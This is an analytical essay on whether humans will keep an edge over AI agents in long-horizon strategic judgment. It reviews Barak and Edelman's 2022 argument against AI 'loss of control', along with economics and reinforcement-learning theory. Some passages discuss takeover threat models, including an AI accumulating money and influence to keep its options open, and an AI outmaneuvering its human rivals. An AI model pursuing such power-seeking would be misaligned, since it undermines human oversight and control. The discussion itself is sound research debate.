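# Will long-horizon strategic judgment stay a human comparative advantage over AI agents?

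## What the claim says and the ideas needed to judge it

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake people at tasks that can be checked soon after they are done, such as programming or engineering design, but to gain little or no edge at setting strategy, where results take years to appear. Barak and Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. The two computer scientists were interested in whether people would keep control of advanced AI, and part of their argument is an imagined contest between a firm with a human chief executive and a firm run entirely by AI.

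A company considering a new market is a typical case. It has to decide whether to enter, with which product, and how much money it is willing to lose before giving up. An AI can collect the sales figures, estimate the costs and draft the paper for the board. The dispute is over who should make the decision, and whether an AI would make it better than an experienced executive.

### Strategic judgment, AI agents and verifiable tasks

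Strategic judgment means choosing goals and committing resources when the results are uncertain, arrive late and depend on what others do. The 2018 management paper *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* proposed interdependence, rather than importance alone, as the test of whether a decision is strategic. Under this test, a decision is more strategic the more it depends on and affects the firm's other current choices, other actors' choices, and the firm's choices at other times. *When are global decisions strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to international business. Entering a market involves all three kinds of interdependence, because the right price depends on where the company manufactures, rivals may respond or enter first, and buying a distribution network now makes some later moves possible and rules out others.

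Leiblein and colleagues add that a wrong choice does little harm if the firm can reverse it, and that a firm is unlikely to choose wrongly if nothing is uncertain. The hard decisions combine irreversible spending with uncertainty. Waiting then has a value of its own, but a competitor can destroy that value by moving first. Interdependence also makes it hard to learn from experience, because a manager who changed six things at once cannot easily tell which of them raised sales.

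An AI agent is an AI model that takes many actions in sequence, using tools, to reach a goal that someone gave it. The model runs inside a "harness", software that supplies it with context, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish. An agent that fails at a long assignment may therefore have good judgment but a poor memory system, or the reverse.

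A verifiable task is one whose result people or computers can check quickly and reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The argument relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by reward. Anyone who can check answers automatically can also reward them automatically, millions of times.

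The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that tasks outside this group have less in common than the label "hard to verify" implies. Some are only expensive to check, and one reader of the essay expects AI to take these over much sooner than the rest. A large drug trial, for example, is very expensive but does produce an answer. A decision to enter a market is harder to check, because nobody can run the same company twice, once in the new market and once out of it. A task with lasting consequences can still be checked early. Barak and Edelman's example is a bridge, which has to stand for a very long time but whose stability engineers can test before anyone builds it.

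### Three meanings of "long horizon"

Writers on AI call a task "long-horizon" when it would take a person a long time, when it takes an agent many steps, or when it takes a long time to find out whether the work was any good. These three measures can vary independently.

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and are based on human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It also does not specify how much guidance the worker gets along the way. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026)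 says the existing tasks cannot settle whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job entirely alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can take many more steps than that, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. They describe a run in a simulated software company that was long only because it went wrong. The agent had to ask a colleague where to find some code, but it renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions over 22 minutes, only two changed anything outside the agent.

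Feedback delay is the calendar time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was good. Take a one-page decision to build a factory. An executive can write it in a few hours and an agent can draft it in a few steps, but the company may need ten years to find out whether it was right. A document this short can still have substance. Van den Steen, in *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy*, defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices sufficient to guide all the others, and by that definition a good one may well fit on a page.

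Intel's plant in New Albany, Ohio, shows how long it can take to learn whether a strategic decision was sound. Intel announced the plant in January 2022 and planned to open it within three years. By February 2025, it expected the first of two production buildings to start work in 2030 or 2031 and the second in 2032, according to Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025). Pat Gelsinger, the chief executive behind the project, had left by then. His successor, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction further and said Intel had invested too much too soon, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). Demand for chips kept growing in the meantime, and *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, June 2026) reported that Intel had canceled plants in three countries and then run out of capacity. Someone judging the 2022 decision in early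 2025 would probably have called it overbuilding, but by mid-2026, with the plant yet to produce a chip, there was reason to think otherwise.

Large software projects can be the opposite. A program might take a skilled engineer weeks and an agent thousands of steps to write, while automated tests can check it in minutes. An agent that finishes such work has shown persistence and technical skill, but the program is weak evidence about whether the agent would choose factories well.

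### Absolute and comparative advantage

Absolute advantage means doing a task better, or with fewer resources, than someone else. Comparative advantage means giving up less other output than they would to do it. Someone can therefore be better at a task without being the right one to do it. Economists have used this distinction since 1817, when David Ricardo explained why a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes every good more efficiently.

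Suppose that an AI and a person can each divide a day however they like between market analyses and strategic plans, and that the quality of the work is the same.

| | Analyses in a day | Plans in a day | Analyses given up for one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Person | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both columns. But it gives up 50 analyses for each plan it writes, while the person gives up only 5, so the person has the comparative advantage in plans. Suppose a company needs one plan a day. If the AI writes it, the company also gets 55 analyses, 50 from the AI's remaining half-day and 5 from the person. If the person writes it, the company also gets 100 analyses from the AI, which is 45 more.

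Arguments that people will keep doing judgment work often take this form. Econlib applies it to radiologists, who discuss findings with patients and weigh whether an abnormality needs treatment. Computing power spent on that work could have been used to read thousands of other scans, so the AI's opportunity cost is high and the radiologist's is low.

### When comparative advantage stops protecting human work

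The arithmetic above depends on the company having only one AI, so that half a day spent on a plan means 50 fewer analyses. If the company can rent a second AI, it can get the plan for half a day's rent and still have all the analyses.

Suppose the AI rents for $600 a day and the person costs $200 a day. A plan from the AI then costs $300, so the company does better to hire the person. If the rent falls to $100, the AI's plan costs $50, and the person keeps the job only by accepting $50 a day. The ratio of 50 to 5 is unchanged and still makes planning the person's best job, because an analysis from the AI now costs $1 and a day of human analyses is worth only $5. But the pay for planning depends on the price of AI, and Ricardo's argument doesn't guarantee that this pay will stay above the cost of living.

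The economics blog Noahpinion defends the optimistic side by pointing out that reducing the physical resources AI uses does not lower its opportunity cost. That is correct while computing capacity is scarce and people have more valuable uses for it. The disagreement is about how quickly capacity grows compared with the uses for it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes the case in which capacity grows without limit and AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. Ricardo's principle does not prevent this, because it does not require both sides to specialize. A large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, and in this economy AI is the large partner.

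Restrepo lists decision making as a likely kind of "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. In his model, AI eventually performs all such work, though people may still do some of it. This puts a ceiling on pay, but average wages still end up higher than they were before such AI existed. The result depends on the assumption that some finite amount of computing can match human strategic judgment, which a firm believer in the human edge would deny.

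Checking the AI's work adds a cost that cheaper computing does not remove. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models a producer who gives a task to AI when computing, plus the wages of the people who review and correct the output, costs no more than human work. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *v* the hours of review needed for AI to replace one hour of human work. Even with free computing, replacing that hour costs *w* × *v*, so AI can save money only if *v* is below one. *v* may be tiny for a program with good tests, but it could approach one for a plan to enter a new market, since a conscientious reviewer has to gather much the same facts and think through the same rivals. In that case people keep the work however cheap AI becomes, provided that firms insist on the review, which they may not. According to MIT Sloan, AI systems produce more code than anyone can realistically audit, and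 the code often ships anyway.

Whether a firm gives a task to AI also depends on the tasks around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a firm can save money by giving AI a step that a person does more cheaply, however large the person's advantage, if AI's advantage on the neighboring steps is large enough. The saving comes from running several steps as one chain, so that nobody has to check each step separately. A strategic plan that falls between an AI's market study and an AI's budget could pass to AI in this way even if the AI were not the better strategist. But the saving depends on a usable check at the end of the chain, which may not be possible for years when the work is strategy.

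### The strong and the weak version

The claim that humans will keep an edge can therefore mean two things. The strong version is that people will remain better at strategy, meaning that they will choose goals and commitments that turn out better than an AI agent's when both have the same information and the same AI help for everything else. The weak version is that people will remain worth employing for strategy, whether or not they are better at it.

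Evidence against the strong version doesn't necessarily refute the weak one. In the table, the AI is the better planner, but at a rent of $600 the company should still hire the person. If AI agents beat experienced executives in a fair trial, the strong version would be false, and whether the weak one held would depend on prices. The weak version can also be false while the strong one is true. If human plans were slightly better but cost a hundred times as much, a small business choosing which products to stock should buy the AI's plan.

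The two versions differ less for large decisions. The table counts plans of equal quality, but a company deciding on a factory needs only one good plan. Intel's Ohio campus is a $28 billion project, so a choice that improved its value by 1% would be worth $280 million, far more than the difference in cost between any executive and any AI. The company would want the better decision-maker at almost any price, so even a small but consistent AI advantage in quality would threaten the weak version too.

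"Better" may also mean better in combination with others. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a small example economy of coders, writers and coordinators. The coordinators score 1 at both coding and writing, while each specialist scores 9 at one of them. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 inside a firm, because she makes everyone else's work fit together. Adding two coordinators to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0. The numbers are invented and everyone in this part of the example is human, so it shows only that someone who comes last in every individual test of task skill can still be well worth paying. Comparing a lone executive with a lone AI would not measure this contribution.

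Barak and Edelman's position doesn't exactly match either version. They write that strategy is not where AI would have a "competitive advantage", a term for the ability to beat rivals, and they expect an AI chief executive to have at most a small advantage over a human one. A small AI advantage would contradict the strong version but not their argument.

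## The 2022 argument that AI makes a better engineer than chief executive

Barak and Edelman argued against what they call the "loss of control" scenario, in which an AI with its own goals outmaneuvers humanity and possibly destroys it. They accepted that AI may one day far outperform people today in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they doubted that such an AI would beat people who had powerful AI tools of their own. They argued that the scenario requires AIs with long-term goals to be so much more useful than other AIs that any company or country without them would fall badly behind.

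### Short-term and long-term goals

In this argument, a goal is short-term if it leads to a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. Picking stocks to maximize next week's return is a short-term goal. Finding a strategy to maximize a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Winning a chess game counts as short-term, even though a program may sacrifice its queen for an advantage that appears many moves later.

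Of the three measures of length in the previous section, feedback delay comes closest to this distinction. But Barak and Edelman also count a plan as longer-term if it is more complex or involves more people and organizations. These criteria can conflict. Planting a forest for timber has a feedback delay of decades but involves few rivals, while a price war may involve a dozen companies and end within a month. It is unclear whether either counts as long-term.

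### The two firms

In the thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competes against a firm that consists entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the outcome depends on how much an AI chief executive adds. People in business can use every tool they have, so a match between an unaided person and a machine, as in chess, would be the wrong comparison.

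Barak and Edelman then describe two ways AI could take part in running a company. An AI adviser would simulate the effects of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive would decide and later check the market share. An AI chief executive would instead pursue a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company follows it to the end, so the owners would have to trust the AI blindly. They compare this strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that is sound only because there is a good answer to every possible reply.

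They saw little or no evidence that strategies of the second kind work in the real world, which is far less predictable than chess. They also doubted that a sensible board would accept one, since people disagree even about how good past human chief executives were. They couldn't rule out that an AI might have a superhuman "gut feeling" for business that it could not explain, but they thought none of AI's successes up to 2022 suggested this.

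This part of the argument is in some tension with the essay's point elsewhere that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. The essay's example is quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover and which undergraduates now learn. If the same is true of strategy, an AI's best plans will come with explanations that a person can follow, and the human-led firm can adopt them. If it isn't, the board has to choose between trusting a plan it can't check and accepting a worse one. A cautious board would then keep its human executive, but that wouldn't show that the executive was the better strategist.

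Chess also suggests that the adviser arrangement may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. In 2022, Barak and Edelman could find no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and they presumed that the human player had become unnecessary.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where Barak and Edelman also posted the essay, made a similar point about Amazon. Its chief executive could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, all condensed by other people. An AI could take in the company's raw records, which the reader estimated at roughly 30 million times as much information. The reader argued that either the extra information helps in setting strategy, which gives the AI a large advantage, or the advisers' analyses already determine the strategy and the chief executive only approves it.

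In the same discussion, Barak replied that he did not expect an AI chief executive to be worse than a human one. He only doubted it would dominate people as chess programs do, because he did not think information processing was what limited a chief executive or a president. Edelman, who comments on the forum as benedelman, added that even if smarter executives perform better, short-term AI tools might provide all of the gain. This deals with the first half of the reader's dilemma by accepting something close to the second.

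### Why extra information processing may stop paying

The central premise is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as predictions reach further into the future. Up to a point, more distant events take more skill and data to predict. But many real systems become unpredictable beyond some finite horizon, where even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman call such systems "chaotic", using the word loosely for systems in which small initial differences lead to large ones later.

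The standard mathematics of chaos shows how severe the limit can be. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is off by a small error *ε₀*, the error after time *t* is roughly

*ε*(*t*) = *ε₀* · e^(*λt*)

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *Δ*. Setting *ε*(*t*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *t* gives the usable range:

*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*Δ*/*ε₀*)

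Because of the logarithm, dividing the initial error by a factor *k* adds (1/*λ*) · ln *k* to the range, however long it was before. If errors double every two days, *λ* is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day.

| Initial error as a share of the tolerance | Usable range |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 53 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about 20 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerance, which no instrument will ever achieve. Real weather is probably even harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each improvement adds less than the one before.

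The formula gives weaker support for a human edge than it appears to, because the result depends on *λ*, which nobody has measured for an industry. If errors about a market double every two years rather than every two days, a thousandfold improvement adds 20 years to the forecast horizon, enough to cover most decisions a company makes. The returns diminish in either case, but without a measured *λ* it is unclear whether they run out after a month or a generation.

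The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works. Someone who misunderstands the market loses accuracy much sooner, and can improve their forecasts a lot by correcting the mistake, even without better measurements. Human executives may be far from the theoretical limit, in which case an AI with a better model of customers and rivals could improve on them considerably.

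Another LessWrong reader, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that chaos theory was the wrong tool. She argued that its central results concern systems that stay within fixed bounds and whose starting state eventually stops mattering, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are nowhere near their limits. An AI could plan around such trends. Barak replied in the comments on his post with Edelman that the future can be split into a predictable trend and a chaotic remainder. He argued that a simple rule captures the trend nearly as well as a complicated one, and that over long periods the remainder is noise that no rule captures. Kosoy answered that slow and fast processes influence each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

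Barak's reply is convincing for trends that everyone can see, like an aging population, but less so for trends that only a few people have noticed. A company can make its fortune by spotting such a trend early, and doing so may well take unusual skill. A simple rule may describe the growth of online shopping very well in hindsight, but somebody in the 1990s still had to pick that trend out of many others.

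### The weather comparison

Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as an analogy. Technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply the further ahead they look. Computer simulations are most useful for forecasts days to weeks ahead, and beyond that the seasonal average is about as accurate. They argue that AI has a similar "sweet spot", with large benefits over horizons that are not too long and little advantage for strategic decisions that look much further ahead.

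One LessWrong reader restated the idea in a more testable form. A stronger and a weaker forecaster both do well at short range and poorly at very long range, so the gap between them should be widest somewhere in the middle.

Hurricane forecasting offers a partial test at ranges of a few days. In the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did, so forecasters had evidently not reached the limit of what anyone could predict. In the worked example above, forecasting one extra day ahead requires cutting the initial error by only 29%, but forecasting ten extra days ahead requires cutting it by 97%. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much further forecasters can go.

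A modest gain in forecasting range can still be very useful. An extra day's warning gives a city more time to evacuate, and a LessWrong reader observed that an army that could forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy could have a major advantage. The essay moves rather quickly from small gains in prediction to small gains in power.

The hurricane results are also relevant to the two firms. The center's forecasters consult many computer models, including DeepMind's, before they issue an official forecast. So for storm paths, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

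This happened at a range where Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel, so it doesn't contradict their main claim. It does count against the assumption that a person with AI advice will at least match the AI. Unlike with markets, everyone knows within a week where a storm went, so developers can test a model on thousands of past forecasts. A storm also doesn't change course because someone has predicted it, while a competitor may.

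### Strategy that does not need distant prediction

Companies can do well without seeing far ahead by reacting quickly. In the formula above, errors grow from the latest measurement, so a retailer that checks its sales and adjusts its prices every morning only needs a forecast until the next morning. An AI that notices more and reacts sooner would gain an advantage even in a market that nobody can predict a month ahead.

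The natural reply is that the human-led firm can use AI for this too. In the LessWrong discussion, Barak described a software company whose leaders choose the direction, while each new feature has to improve something measurable, such as how fast a page loads or how many people click on an advertisement. AI could do nearly all the work on those features. The human executive is then a handicap only where the firm has to wait for approval. The later section on competition between firms covers whether they can wait without falling behind.

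Reacting quickly is also of limited use when a company can't undo a commitment. Intel could slow construction of its Ohio plant when its outlook changed, but it couldn't recover the money it had spent or make chips there before the plant was finished. Such decisions still depend on some view of the distant future, so the argument that prediction has limits applies most strongly to them.

A LessWrong reader argued that an AI could also deal with an unpredictable future by keeping its options open. It could accumulate money and influence, which are useful for nearly every purpose, and decide later what to do with them. This would take only ordinary foresight, not an elaborate plan. Edelman asked why such an AI would be more likely to succeed than ambitious people with AI tools, and the reader agreed that such people might succeed as well. The exchange gives neither the AI nor those people an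 advantage, which is enough for the essay's purpose but doesn't show that people would do better.

Companies can also try many things and keep what works. Suppose each new product has a 10% chance of success. A company that launches 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes are independent, and it doesn't need to predict which one will succeed. A better strategist who picks products with a 15% chance is 50% more likely to succeed with a single launch, but with 20 launches the chance of at least one success rises only from 88% to 96%. If AI makes trials much cheaper, good judgment about which ones to run becomes less valuable, whether the judgment is human or artificial. This doesn't help a company that needs to build a factory, because it can rarely afford to build 20 and keep the most profitable one.

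### One exploitable case, and long plans outside the boardroom

A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog post complained that they had taken on too little of the burden of proof. The reader argued that the post's title implies there are no situations in which a very deep strategy beats people, but an AI needs to find only one.

Finance might be such a situation. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. A very small advantage in prediction can therefore produce a fortune if someone can use it repeatedly. A company enters a new market or builds a factory only a few times in a decade, so an equally small advantage would help it far less.

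Edelman's comments partly answer this. He thought that the methods people use to restrain each other, such as alliances and the threat of retaliation, would also work against an AI, as long as it was not much more capable than its human-run opponents. In business, the equivalent is rivals copying a winning move or regulators stopping it. Whether they do so in time depends on how quickly the first winner can turn its profit into further advantages, and the limits of prediction don't determine how fast that happens.

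A second reader of the blog post objected to the division of jobs, because scientists and engineers also plan over years. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned that outline into a proof. A good software engineer thinks early about how a program will have to grow. Many chief executives, however, focus mainly on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election.

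A possible reply appears in Barak's later *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), where he suggests that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, divided the work into intermediate results. The task then becomes a series of shorter ones, each of which a mathematician can check. But this reply applies better to carrying out a research program than to choosing one. Hamilton could verify each step without knowing whether the whole approach would succeed.

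A former OpenAI researcher in the LessWrong discussion drew a more general conclusion from the same observation, suggesting that most long-range planning consists of short-range thinking about a long-range question. Planning a factory involves estimating demand, imagining what rivals will do, looking for weak points and revising the plan, and each of these steps takes minutes or hours. An AI that had learned such steps from quick feedback might plan decades ahead about as well as people do. He was less sure that this applied to forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may take much longer stretches of thought.

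The reader's objection and these replies suggest that both jobs mix short-horizon and long-horizon decisions. Engineers make some decisions that nobody can judge for years, and chief executives make many that they can check within a week. "AI engineer" and "AI chief executive" are convenient labels for the two ends of a scale from short-horizon to long-horizon work.

### What has changed since 2022

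Barak and Edelman presented their claims as more likely true than false, though Edelman was less convinced than Barak. A preface to the LessWrong version says the article's views are closer to Barak's. When a critic attacked their use of data on executives' test scores, Edelman agreed that this "might be the weakest" point in the article. He added that good evidence on whether intelligence improves long-term planning is very hard to find, which was a major source of his own doubt about the thesis.

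Their account of how companies train AI is now out of date. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they expected useful systems to come mostly from other methods. They also argued that the learning signal weakens as rewards become more distant, which the next section examines. By the end of 2025, AI companies were investing heavily in reinforcement learning for language models. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where AI learns to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Reinforcement learning has thus reached ordinary office work, but mainly tasks with outcomes that someone can verify, which is where the essay expected AI to do well.

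They also suggested that limits on computing power might keep AI from greatly speeding up its own improvement. Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, has since become more open to the possibility. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that capabilities are still growing exponentially and that the growth rate may recently have increased as developers start to use AI to build AI.

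Barak's view of what AI can plan has changed too. The 2022 essay left open whether anyone would build an AI that could "conceive and execute long-term plans". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he applies the same words to an existing model. An OpenAI system had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. By the 2022 essay's definitions, however, this was a short-term goal, because mathematicians could judge the result as soon as they had it. The system sustained a very long line of reasoning, but it did not have to commit resources and wait years to learn whether it had chosen well.

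One passage in the same post is harder to reconcile with the older argument. Discussing attackers and defenders, Barak writes that a player with a significant advantage in intelligence could predict the opponent's strategy, apart from random choices, and could use strategies the opponent didn't know existed. That is close to the "three-dimensional chess" he and Edelman doubted in 2022. He assumes that the side with more computing power has the advantage, and hopes it will be the defenders.

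In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, from November 2025, Barak had also considered what might happen if AI time horizons continued to double every six months or so. Because people divide their work into days, weeks and quarters, he wrote, an AI whose time horizon passed a certain length might be able to simulate any group of people working for any length of time. He offered this as one possibility among several. An AI that could replace a whole management team would match human strategy without necessarily improving on it, which is compatible with the claim that AI has no great advantage in strategy but would largely undermine the claim that people have one.

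More recently, Barak has relied less on what AI can't do and more on what people should choose. He writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI should serve humanity rather than lead it, and that he would not want an AI to decide for itself to leak government secrets, even in a good cause. In his forum comments, he argues that an economy has no single goal that would justify handing it over to the most capable planner, and that people can decide to keep it centered on what they value. This argument for human control would hold even if AI turned out to be a much better strategist.

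Barak still holds the part of the argument about results that arrive late. He advises AI safety researchers to choose jobs where they can measure their impact within about a year, because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain". In *Math after AI* (2026), he applies the idea to basic science, although in 2022 he had listed scientific papers among short-term products. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. Both now have military uses, number theory in cryptography and relativity in satellite navigation. Barak warns that anyone who believes AI inherently can't pose problems or build theories will be disappointed. But he would not replace human scholars with AI any time soon, because even if the AI's work were just as valuable, it would take too long to find out. For the same reason,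 nobody could quickly show that the human scholars were better.

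## Why it is hard to learn from results that arrive late

Besides the limits of prediction, Barak and Edelman had a second reason to doubt an AI chief executive. Even where a good ten-year strategy exists, an AI has to learn how to find it, and they argued that the training signal may shrink exponentially as the delay before the reward grows. The underlying problem, which is much older than language models, is credit assignment: working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result.

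Suppose a company makes 100 decisions over five years while entering a new market, and the venture ends in profit. The profit doesn't show whether a price cut in the second year helped or hurt. A system that learns only from the final profit has to compare many such ventures to find out.

### How one reward spreads over every action

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability *π*(*a* | *s*) of taking action *a* in situation, or "state", *s*. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start to the result, and *H* is the number of actions in it. The basic policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

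*g* = *R* · [∇ log *π*(*a₁* | *s₁*) + … + ∇ log *π*(*a_H* | *s_H*)]

where *R* is the reward for the whole episode. Each term in the brackets is the change that would make one of the actions taken more likely. The method averages *g* over many episodes, takes a small step in that direction and starts again.

*R* stands outside the brackets, so every action gets the same multiplier. If the market entry earns a reward of 1, all 100 decisions become more likely, including the blunders. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions, which all receive the same penalty as the mistake. Averaging over many episodes eventually separates good actions from bad ones, because blunders turn up more often in failed episodes, but longer episodes require more averaging.

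The terms in the brackets are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If no term's variance exceeds *C*, and *R* lies between 0 and 1, the variance of *g* is at most *C* × *H*. Averaging over *N* episodes divides the variance by *N*, so a task with ten times as many steps may need ten times as many episodes to give an equally clear signal. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound and also measures the noise in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, each with a single reward at the end. Lengthening the episodes from 5 steps to 200, a factor of 40, raised the noise relative to the signal about 41-fold for the pendulum and 28-fold for the robot.

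An earlier experiment found a similar linear relationship. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to label handwritten digits and increased the number of earlier actions the algorithm credited for each reward, up to an effective horizon of 256. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a constant plus a multiple of the horizon. They point out that this setup leaves out exploration, the problem of finding any reward in the first place.

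One standard change is to credit an action only with rewards that come after it, since it can't have caused the earlier ones. According to *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), this can make the variance independent of *H*. The change doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward follows every action. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) varies the model's parameters instead of its individual actions, which removes this source of noise. Long tasks can still be harder for this method, because their rewards may be rarer or less informative.

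*H* is the number of actions, so by this formula a single decision followed by a ten-year wait is no noisier than one followed by a ten-minute wait. Delay still makes learning harder, because it limits how many episodes anyone can collect and leaves time for recessions, wars and new inventions to change *R* regardless of what the company decided.

### Dead ends and combination locks

Barak and Edelman's own argument is about episodes that never produce a useful reward. They imagine a system that receives a reward only after *H* steps and may hit a dead end at any step. Every attempt that hits a dead end gets the same reward of zero. If the risk is 1% per step, the chance of reaching the end is 0.99^*H*. About 37% of 100-step attempts reach it, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do, or one in 23,000.

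| Risk of a dead end per step | Attempts that survive 100 steps | Attempts that survive 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The table also shows that the obstacle can disappear as a system becomes more reliable at single steps. A tenfold improvement takes it from almost no successes on 1,000-step tasks to plenty, and the system can gain that reliability from much shorter tasks.

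The combination lock is a harder version of this problem. At each of *H* steps there are *A* possible actions, only one of which is right, and the reward comes only after the last step. Random search needs on the order of *A^H* tries, so ten options at each of ten steps take about 10 billion. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the problem back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and shows that a common learning method leaves its estimates unchanged until it happens to try the whole correct sequence. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a similar chain of decisions, even the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, can be exponentially small in *H*, so averaging over more samples doesn't help either.

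A better search method can open the lock quickly. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a version with two actions at each step. Random search needs about 2^*N* attempts to open a lock with *N* steps, or roughly a quadrillion for 50 steps. A learner that deliberately heads for places it hasn't visited needs at most 50, because it learns the right move at one more place on each attempt.

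This works only if the learner can tell where it is. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) considers a lock that shows the same blank signal until the last step, and every possible method again needs exponentially many attempts to solve it. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) proves a similar result for learners that get no information about the hidden state.

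Business strategy gives more feedback than the blank lock and less than the visible one. A company entering a market sees its orders and costs every month and can correct some mistakes early. It can't see whether a rival has already decided to retaliate, or whether this year's loss is the normal cost of building market share or the start of a failure. But many strategies usually work tolerably well, so *A^H* overstates how long a company would have to search.

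### One bit for each verdict

There is also a limit on how much a verdict can teach, however clever the learner. A pass-or-fail result that has probability *p* of being a pass carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when passes and failures are equally likely, and it is only 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts pass. If a company simulator gives one verdict per simulated year, 10,000 company-years yield at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text take up on a computer. If a strategy needs ten years to prove itself, the same simulation yields at most 1,000 bits.

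The philosopher Toby Ord applied this limit to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). These models first learn by predicting the next token, or fragment of text, in a large collection of writing. Ord estimates that each token supplies up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later in this training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a long task may write a million tokens before it receives a pass or fail result, which supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token. Training on month-long projects would be slower still, at one bit a month for each project.

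Ord describes these figures as upper limits. A partial score can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

The ceiling matters less to a learner with a lot of prior knowledge. Ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024, so a model trained on descriptions of about a thousand plausible ways to enter a market might in principle need only a few results to choose between them. Luck greatly increases the number of results needed. If one strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, a company would have to try each about 1,600 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

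A learner can also use more than the final result. A year of business produces prices, order volumes and announcements by competitors, and a system that learns to predict them can take in far more than the one bit of information in a success-or-failure result. But it learns how the market behaved under the decisions somebody actually made, and still has to infer what would have happened under different ones.

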